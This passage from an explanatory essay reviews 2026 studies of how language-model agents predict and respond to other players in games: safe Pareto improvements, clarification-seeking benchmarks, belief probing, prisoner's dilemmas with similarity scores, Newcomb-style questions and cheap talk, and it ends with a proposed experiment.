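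In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often the various schemes help. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with payoffs between 0 and 1. In each game, they checked whether a safe Pareto improvement existed, and whether both players could gain but preferred different improvements.

| Scheme | Games with an improvement | Games where the players would have to bargain |
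|---|---|---|
| Changed objectives | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Token games | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Changed objectives with payments | 12.1% | 7.4% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 8.4% |

Payments make improvements much more common, but in 33% of all games a token game with payments can benefit only one player. The calculations also assume that players can pay each other any amount at no cost. Random games aren't a sample of real disputes, so the percentages are more useful for comparing the schemes than for predicting how often principals could use them.

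Payments also give the players more to bargain over. Even when they don't need to agree on how the original game would go, they may still need to agree on how to divide the gains from an improvement, which brings back part of the equilibrium selection problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat the value of each improvement to each player as common knowledge. In practice, that value depends on each player's private beliefs about how the original game would have gone, and players who want a larger share have a reason to misstate those beliefs.

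## What do current language-model agents do when instructions say nothing about the other side?

Developers now build most AI agents by connecting a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The principal usually describes the task in a few sentences rather than a payoff table, so the model has to supply the response rule itself. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that developers train and test models as though the rest of the world were fixed, because neither old text nor a benchmark reacts to what the model does.

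An agent can do badly here because it predicted the other side wrongly, because it predicted correctly but failed to work out the best action, or because it pursued an objective that its principal wouldn't have chosen. These problems need different fixes, and an agent's score alone is not enough to tell which occurred.

### Noticing that something is missing

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions for long tasks that agents could complete or make good progress on. Of the 285 resulting tasks, 100 involved using software tools, 100 repairing code and 85 office work in a simulated company. Agents attempted the tasks with and without a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model, which had the original instructions, played the user.

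For the tool-use tasks, this is the percentage that each model completed in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Full instructions | One piece missing | One missing, can ask | Two pieces missing | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
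| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

Part of the drop from the first column comes from how the tasks were chosen. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that the first three models could do, and picked half of the incomplete versions because agents had failed them in every trial run. The table therefore doesn't show how often ordinary instructions lead to failure. It is more informative about the effect of asking. Asking raised every model's score, but none got back to its original score, although the simulated user knew everything that was missing. GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to, and the Gemini models asked too little.

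Vague wording could do more harm than a plain omission. When the instructions mentioned "the file" without naming it, agents often picked one confidently, whereas deleting the reference entirely sometimes led them to notice the gap and ask. Agents may also miss the absence of a response rule, because an instruction such as "set competitive prices" looks complete even though it doesn't say how the competitor will react. Pu and colleagues removed goals, constraints, inputs and background knowledge, but didn't study missing information about how others would react.

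Agents also need to distinguish doubt about the request from doubt about their next action. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had five models report the two separately and ask the user when their doubt about the request was high enough. Half of the tasks lacked necessary details. In a simulated household, this improved the agents' F1 score by 73% on average compared with reporting a single confidence number. The F1 score here measures how well agents ask about unclear tasks without asking about clear ones.

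Uncertainty about a competitor doesn't fit well under either heading. The shop owner's request and the steps for changing a price may both be clear, but whether a lower price will start a price war is still uncertain.

### Predicting the other side and acting on the prediction

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, distinguished what a model could predict from what it did. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game. One kind was repeated two-by-two games, tested over 800 trials, in which the opponent drew every move from the same distribution. The model saw both sides' payoffs and all past moves, and had to answer with a single letter.

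Sobotka and colleagues measured the models' beliefs by asking the models to state them and by training a linear probe, a simple statistical model that makes predictions from the language model's internal activity. The probe was more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five comparisons. It shows what information is present in the model, but the model may not use that information.

The predictions got worse when the model had to combine several steps. When the prompt described two types of opponent by how often each played each move, the probe identified the right type more than 75% of the time for the larger models. When the model had to work out how each type would play from that type's payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to chance. An agent in the Up/Down game has to make a simpler inference of this kind, deriving the other party's response from the second number in each cell.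 The models also became worse at updating their beliefs as the games went on.

Even so, poor prediction explains only part of the poor play. In about 95% of games, a best response to the probe's prediction would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, that best response would have captured 96.2% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the opponent would have allowed, but Llama's actual play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded prediction into the prompt, the models changed their moves a good deal but didn't reliably earn more, partly because they favoured particular action letters.

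Because the opponents in these games ignored the agent's moves, a best response was the right objective, and the models failed to use information they had. The result may not hold for agents that can reason at length before acting, since the tested models had to answer with one letter. The prompt also included a warning that players might adapt, which gave the models some reason to try to influence an opponent whose strategy was fixed.

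### What one sentence about the other player changes

The experiment in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to leaving out how the other side will respond. Nine models played a single prisoner's dilemma, with ten samples for each decision. Some prompts didn't mention how similar the two players were, some gave a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and some said the score was currently unavailable.

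| Model | Similarity not mentioned | As the stated score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Goes from always defecting to always cooperating, with the change complete somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates most at a score of 80% (in 7 of 10 samples), then returns to defecting |
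| GPT-4o | Mixes | Mixes, with slowly increasing cooperation |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. This is consistent with assuming that the other player chooses independently, but it doesn't prove that the models assumed this, because defection is also the dominant strategy. However, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable.

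The results at 100% reflect the models' objectives more than their predictions. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason that the other player was a separate decision-maker it couldn't control, so it defected, as a causal decision theorist would. Models that cooperated often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice and used it to calculate an expected payoff, as an evidential decision theorist would. Their written reasoning almost always appealed to their own payoff and seldom to the players' joint welfare, so they seem to have cooperated because they thought it would get them a higher payoff.

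A similarity score doesn't specify what a player who doesn't match the agent will do. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Let *s* be the similarity. If a player who doesn't match defects whatever the agent does, an evidential reasoner expects 2*s* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates when *s* > 1/2. If a player who doesn't match does the opposite of the agent, defecting is worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*, so the reasoner cooperates only when *s* > 3/4. Kundu and colleagues found that models mostly made the first assumption and occasionally the second. Two agents with the same objective and the same similarity score of 60% could therefore choose differently.

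Models also relied too much on the score. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma generally disregarded such scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Anyone who can insert a sentence about the other player into an agent's instructions may be able to change what the agent does, even if the sentence is uninformative.

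Kundu and colleagues also had five of the models judge their similarity to one another from their answers and reasoning on existing tests. On a very difficult exam, the models rated themselves as highly similar even though their answers often disagreed. They earned an average of 1.62 in the prisoner's dilemma with these inflated ratings, compared with 1.02 with scores based on actual agreement, which was barely more than from mutual defection. They gained because they all overestimated their similarity. A player that recognized the ratings were inflated could have defected and exploited the others.

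### How models answer Newcomb-like questions

Questions about imaginary cases make it easier to test whether a model understands a decision theory separately from whether it agrees with the theory. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors released a dataset of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, such as games against copies of oneself. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%, and 130 about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

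Recent models make very few mistakes on questions that have correct answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. A model at this level can work out what follows from a clearly described predictor or copy, so if it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, misunderstanding is probably not the reason.

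The attitude questions have no agreed answers. The 2024 work found that more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more, and Kundu and colleagues cite a similar finding from Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. But answering "one box" doesn't identify a model's objective precisely, because agents that score whole policies also take one box.

It is also unclear how well these answers predict what agents do. A model answering the questions is told that there is a predictor or a copy, while an agent at work would have to notice it. Training could also make an agent behave differently from the theory it endorses, since a value-based learner can settle only on defection against its own copy. Agents with more capable models may well choose better when given a description of the response rule, but a high score on DTBench isn't evidence that they would ask for one if it were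 missing.

### Repeated games with and without messages

In a repeated game, agents can learn about each other from past moves and may also be able to talk. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested four small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Pairs of agents played one of four games for ten rounds, with the game described in one of six ways, such as a business or team matter. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each agent sent the other a one-sentence, non-binding message before every move.

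Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. The rate fell by 83.2 percentage points for Qwen but only 8.3 for Falcon. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and less steady in five, all of which described the game as a social or team situation.

When instructions say nothing about the other side, agents' behaviour is hard to explain as a reaction to uncertainty about their partners. In a game called Harmony, action A pays 5 against A and 3 against B, while action B pays 1 against A and 0 against B. A pays more whatever the partner does, so an agent does not need to predict its partner's move to choose well. Yet in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs, both agents switched between A and B every round. In most of these pairs, the agents switched in step and averaged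 2.5 each per round, when both could have had 5 by staying with A.

Messages raised average payoffs by about 0.4 to 1.0 per round, depending on the game, mainly because more pairs settled on A. The content of the messages seems to have mattered in at least two models, Qwen and Falcon, which switched more often in the prisoner's dilemma when Lorè and colleagues removed the part of their internal activity that distinguished cooperative messages from self-interested ones. This doesn't mean the agents had learned how their partners would respond. A message doesn't lower the sender's payoff or commit it to a move, so a partner with something to gain could promise A and play B. The models are also much smaller than the best available ones, so their switching rates are a poor guide to how the best models would play.

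### Asking a principal who doesn't know

Asking for clarification works well in the study by Pu and colleagues because somebody knows the answer, but a shop's owner may not know any better than the agent how a competitor will respond.

A price cut earns the shop an extra $500 a day if its competitor ignores the cut and loses it $200 a day if the competitor matches it. If the two responses are equally likely, cutting is worth $150 a day on average. If the owner knows which response is coming, the agent can ask her and cut only when the competitor will ignore it, which is worth $250 a day on average. Her answer is therefore worth $100 a day. If she can only guess, and is right 70% of the time whichever response is coming, her guess is worth nothing, because the agent would cut whatever she said. Even when she guesses that the competitor will match, there is a 30% chance that it won't, so cutting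 is worth 0.3 × $500 − 0.7 × $200 = $10 a day. If she is right 80% of the time, her guess is worth $30 a day.

Pu and colleagues point out that asking questions interrupts people, delays the work and can erode trust. Their simulated user answers only questions about the deleted information and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment. An agent that asked how a competitor would react would normally get that reply, and a real owner who didn't know might say the same.

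A principal who can't say how a competitor will respond can still give the agent useful information. She may know whether the competitor can see the shop's prices or afford a price war, which would rule out some responses. She can also say whether the agent may announce a pricing policy in advance and how large a loss she would accept. Her loss limit helps the agent choose between preparing for the worst response and averaging over the possible ones. An agent that asks how the competitor will respond and gets no answer should therefore ask the principal how to handle that uncertainty. None of the studies described here tests whether agents do this.

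### An experiment that would isolate the omission

None of these studies isolates the effect of leaving the response rule out of the instructions. Kundu and colleagues come closest, but they always showed the models the other player's payoffs, and defection was the dominant action. Pu and colleagues removed other kinds of information. In the two-by-two games that Sobotka and colleagues used, the opponent's moves never depended on the agent's.

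A better experiment could use the Up/Down game and show the agent only its own payoffs. Every agent would get the same goal, and the instructions would differ only in what they said about the other party:

| What the instructions say about the other party | Agent's best choice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Depends on how the agent fills the gap |
| Nobody knows how it will respond | Depends on the agent's objective |
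| It has already chosen, without any information about the agent | Down |
| It will see the agent's row, and will answer Up with Right and Down with Left | Up |
| It has already predicted the agent's row, and chose Right if it expected Up and Left if it expected Down | Disputed |

The experimenters would ask the agent which column it expected if it chose Up, and which if it chose Down. They would ask this in separate runs, because making a prediction first could change the agent's choice. If the agent gave the same forecast for both rows under instructions that didn't mention the other party, it would be treating the other party's choice as fixed.

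If the prediction is accurate, the last two rows of the table give the agent the same payoffs, 3 for Up and 2 for Down. An agent that forecast the columns correctly in both cases but chose Up only when the other party moved second would be showing a causal objective, not a failure of prediction. One that chose Down even when the other party would see its row would have failed to act on a correct forecast.

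The experimenters could then add a principal who knows the response rule in only half of the runs, and record whether the agent asks about it and what it does when the principal answers "I don't know". They should also shuffle the names of the actions, because the models choose some letters more often than others. Ten samples per condition would be far too few, since detecting a change from 50% to 60% in how often an agent chooses Up would take roughly 400 runs of each version.
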